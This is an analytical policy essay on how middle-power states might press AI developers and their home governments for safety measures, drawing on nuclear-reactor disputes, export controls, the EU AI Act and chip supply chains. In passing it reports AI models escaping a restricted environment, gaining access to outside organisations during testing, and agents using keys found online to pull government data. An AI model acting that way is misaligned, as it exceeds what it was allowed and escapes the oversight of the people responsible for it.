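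Private testers can disagree with a developer about what a result means, and nobody has the authority to settle the disagreement. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had governments and outside organisations attack its safeguards for thousands of hours, and none found a method that broadly defeated them. Amazon's security researchers then found a narrower way around them. American officials thought this serious enough to act on, while Anthropic considered the results minor and said other public models could do the same.

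*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) proposes a role for exposed states. It argues that AI systems will stay opaque, so oversight will shift from understanding the models to certifying and auditing the organisations that build them. Technically capable middle powers could do this work when the United States and China do not trust each other. The idea is attractive, but auditors would need access, and each great power would have to accept an auditor that its rival also trusts.

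### Secrecy and copying

Austria could read the requirements that it accused the Czech regulator of applying too loosely, but the American government's standard for AI models is largely secret. An executive order of June 2026 told the national security agencies to build a classified test of how well models can hack (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, officials reportedly completed the framework for reviewing new models in early August but declined to publish it.

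Military use makes inspection harder still. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* describes the conflict between the United States and Iran, which began in February 2026, as the first in which the American military used frontier AI on such a scale. Temelín had no military role, but a government whose forces rely on an AI model will not readily let foreigners look for the model's weaknesses, even if civilians also use it.

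Irish police were allowed to inspect Sellafield's security in confidence, and a similar arrangement could also protect commercial secrets. Foreign testers would examine a model on the developer's premises and take away their findings but not the model. Their government would have to trust their word.

The reactors at Temelín and Sellafield stay where they were built, but someone can copy a trained model's files to another country in hours. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training is harder to move because it needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, but a company with data centres in several countries could move a training run between them. A useful order would therefore have to bind the developer and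 not just one site, and it would do little about rival models of similar ability.

### The halts of 2026

Three interruptions to frontier AI in 2026 are well documented.

| When | Who acted | What stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June to 1 July | US Commerce Department | Foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, which Anthropic then withdrew from everyone | National security |
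| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face break-in and a new model's hacking ability |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools | A model's escape from a restricted environment |

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the controls on the company's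 "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

No exposed state is known to have asked for the order, which excluded foreigners. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, the stronger model, returned only for selected organisations based in the United States. The order restricted access but did not stop Anthropic from training new models, so it did not address the risk of accidents inside the laboratory. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) attributes the decision to lift the restrictions partly to the availability of comparable models elsewhere.

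OpenAI's pauses come closer to what an exposed state might demand. In August the company stopped some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that its competitors signed a joint letter on "pacing" development but did not stop work. OpenAI's September pause was broader, and the company decided not to resume training the model that had escaped. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the safeguards for the work that now continues.

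Australia cannot be credited with OpenAI's September pause. The escape that caused it happened on 20 September, and Albanese did not reveal the Medicare breach until the 24th. OpenAI already knew it faced trouble with the Australian government, which may have made it more willing to be cautious, but it gave the new escape as its reason for pausing.

These episodes weaken the claim that nobody can stop frontier AI work. The June order took effect within hours, whereas Sweden took almost three years to close one reactor after deciding to. But in each case the developer or its own government made the decision, and none of the pauses lasted long. An exposed state could cite them as evidence that a pause is feasible, but not that a foreign government has ever obtained one.

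### The European Commission's powers

The EU has the most leverage of any exposed party because it can close a large market. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual sales, or €15 million if that is more. The law applies to American and Chinese companies that offer models in the EU.

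The Act has already influenced developers' written policies. OpenAI, for example, has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for models that fall under the Act, in addition to its own safety policy.

The first serious test concerns two of the summer's break-ins, OpenAI's at Hugging Face and one in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. In October the Commission asked both companies for information on security, external evaluation and monitoring. It had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission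 was still assessing the companies' replies in early December.

The investigations may fail because the Act exempts research. Both incidents happened during internal tests, and some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still show a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument makes sense if a company later sells the model in Europe, because its customers would be exposed to any risks the developer failed to check for, but it is much weaker if the model is only ever used internally.

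Even a complete ban from the European market would not stop a company from training models in Texas. Europeans would lose the product and still bear part of the risk, much as Lithuania did when it refused electricity from Astravets. A large fine is more promising because it can make careless research more expensive than careful research, wherever the work takes place.

### Chip machines, data centres and alliances

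The Netherlands appears to have even stronger leverage. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and frontier AI depends on those chips. The University of Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) cites ASML as an example of leverage that can far exceed a country's diplomatic weight.

In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan tested this by interviewing former American and Dutch officials about negotiations between 2022 and 2024. Washington wanted the Netherlands to stop sales of an older type of ASML machine to China. The Dutch imposed controls in 2023, and would not have done so then without American pressure. The United States could have imposed its own controls on the machines because they contain American technology, including a light source made in San Diego. It held back mainly to preserve its alliances, and no former American official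 named Dutch retaliation as a reason.

Dylan concludes that a country needs three things for real leverage: an asset the great power cannot easily replace, a smaller loss than its opponent if it withholds the asset, and the ability to withstand retaliation. The Netherlands had only the first. The case is a limited test, since the Dutch were resisting a request and never threatened to cut the Americans off. Even a threat would have been slow to work, because chip factories could have kept using the machines they already had, at least until they needed ASML's engineers for repairs, and data centres would have kept their existing chips.

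A safety demand backed by several supplier countries would carry more weight than a Dutch one and be harder to punish. Germany makes the mirrors and lasers for ASML's machines, South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies essential materials. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that these countries should organise their mutual dependence with the United States but not use it as a weapon. It also argues that even a cautious joint effort could provoke American conditions on chip exports or pressure through security ties. Each country would therefore have to risk its own industry, and perhaps its defence, for a shared benefit.

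Hosting data centres gives a country less bargaining power. A host country can refuse planning permission or electricity and regulate activity on its territory, for which it would itself be a state of origin. But developers can usually build elsewhere, and much of the most important training already takes place in the United States.

Alliances can also work against the exposed states. Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, which stated that members could not also join "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The letter was aimed immediately at a Chinese-led organisation, but its wording could also cover an independent group of middle powers. Austria bargained from inside the EU, which the Czechs wanted to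 join, whereas today's exposed states mostly belong to groups that Washington leads.

### Why a state of origin might still agree

Exposed states could still make progress without a strong threat, because only a few developers need watching. The Center for American Progress puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, with a small group of American and Chinese companies behind them. Power reactors, by contrast, operate in more than 30 countries. This advantage will shrink as more companies learn to build dangerous models, which gives exposed states a reason to negotiate early.

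The United States is also exposed to risks from its own AI developers. OpenAI has confirmed, for instance, that its agents used keys they found online to get data from the Census Bureau. Belarus could put a reactor near Vilnius and far from most of its own people, but a developer cannot confine the risk of an escaped model to other countries. Containment that protects the United States will generally protect Australia too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to encourage international collaboration on the pace of development.

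States that share a danger may still disagree about how much of it to accept, since the state of origin also gets most of the profits and the military advantage. Forethought, a research group, advises middle powers to demand a slowdown but warns that the United States may refuse, because a pause would mean giving up a great deal if the risk of losing control of AI turned out to be low.

Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's bases, and five western European countries that hosted American missiles let Soviet inspectors in. So military secrecy does not always prevent verification. However, each superpower gave up missiles in exchange for the other's doing the same, and a country without frontier AI has nothing similar to trade. Copies of software are also harder to count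 than missiles.

Exposed states have even helped to end France's atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific, though these were weapons tests and not power generation. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over the tests. The Court ordered France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on their territory, but France ignored the order. In 1974, after protests across the region, French leaders announced that they would stop testing in the atmosphere. The Court held that these public statements bound France, and it closed the case.

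France gave up little, because it could continue its nuclear tests underground. The case therefore suggests asking AI developers to pursue their existing aims more safely, such as by testing models on networks cut off from the internet. It also suggests that a president's public promise about AI could matter legally if a court had jurisdiction. France had accepted the Court's jurisdiction when the case began, but withdrew its acceptance in January 1974.

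### Benefits and commercial motives

Exposed states also use the technology they complain about. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and foreign customers lost access to it in June along with everyone else. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, in an interview by Reed, argues that most countries outside the United States and China are on course to bear all of the risk and get almost none of the benefit. His claim is more accurate about profits and strategic advantage than about the usefulness of the products. Danes bought electricity from Barsebäck while campaigning to close it, and this did not make their fear of an accident less reasonable. But a government whose hospitals and companies depend on a model has a better case for safeguards than for a ban.

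The suspicion of commercial motives is harder to dismiss. Brookings recommends that middle powers build their own AI industries by concentrating on hospitals, power grids and other systems where buyers care about a supplier's legal jurisdiction as well as its price. The June order justified this concern by showing that Washington could cut off foreign customers overnight. But preferring local suppliers on security grounds also brings them business, whether or not their models are safer. The EU, which may soon investigate two American companies, is offering up to €10 billion of public money for its own AI computing centres.

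One test is whether a state applies the same rule to its own companies. The AI Act passes fairly well, since it binds the French developer Mistral as well as OpenAI. A demand to inspect unreleased models might fail, because if the lawyers who read the Act's research exemption broadly are right, Europe would be asking the United States for access that it does not require its own laboratories to give.
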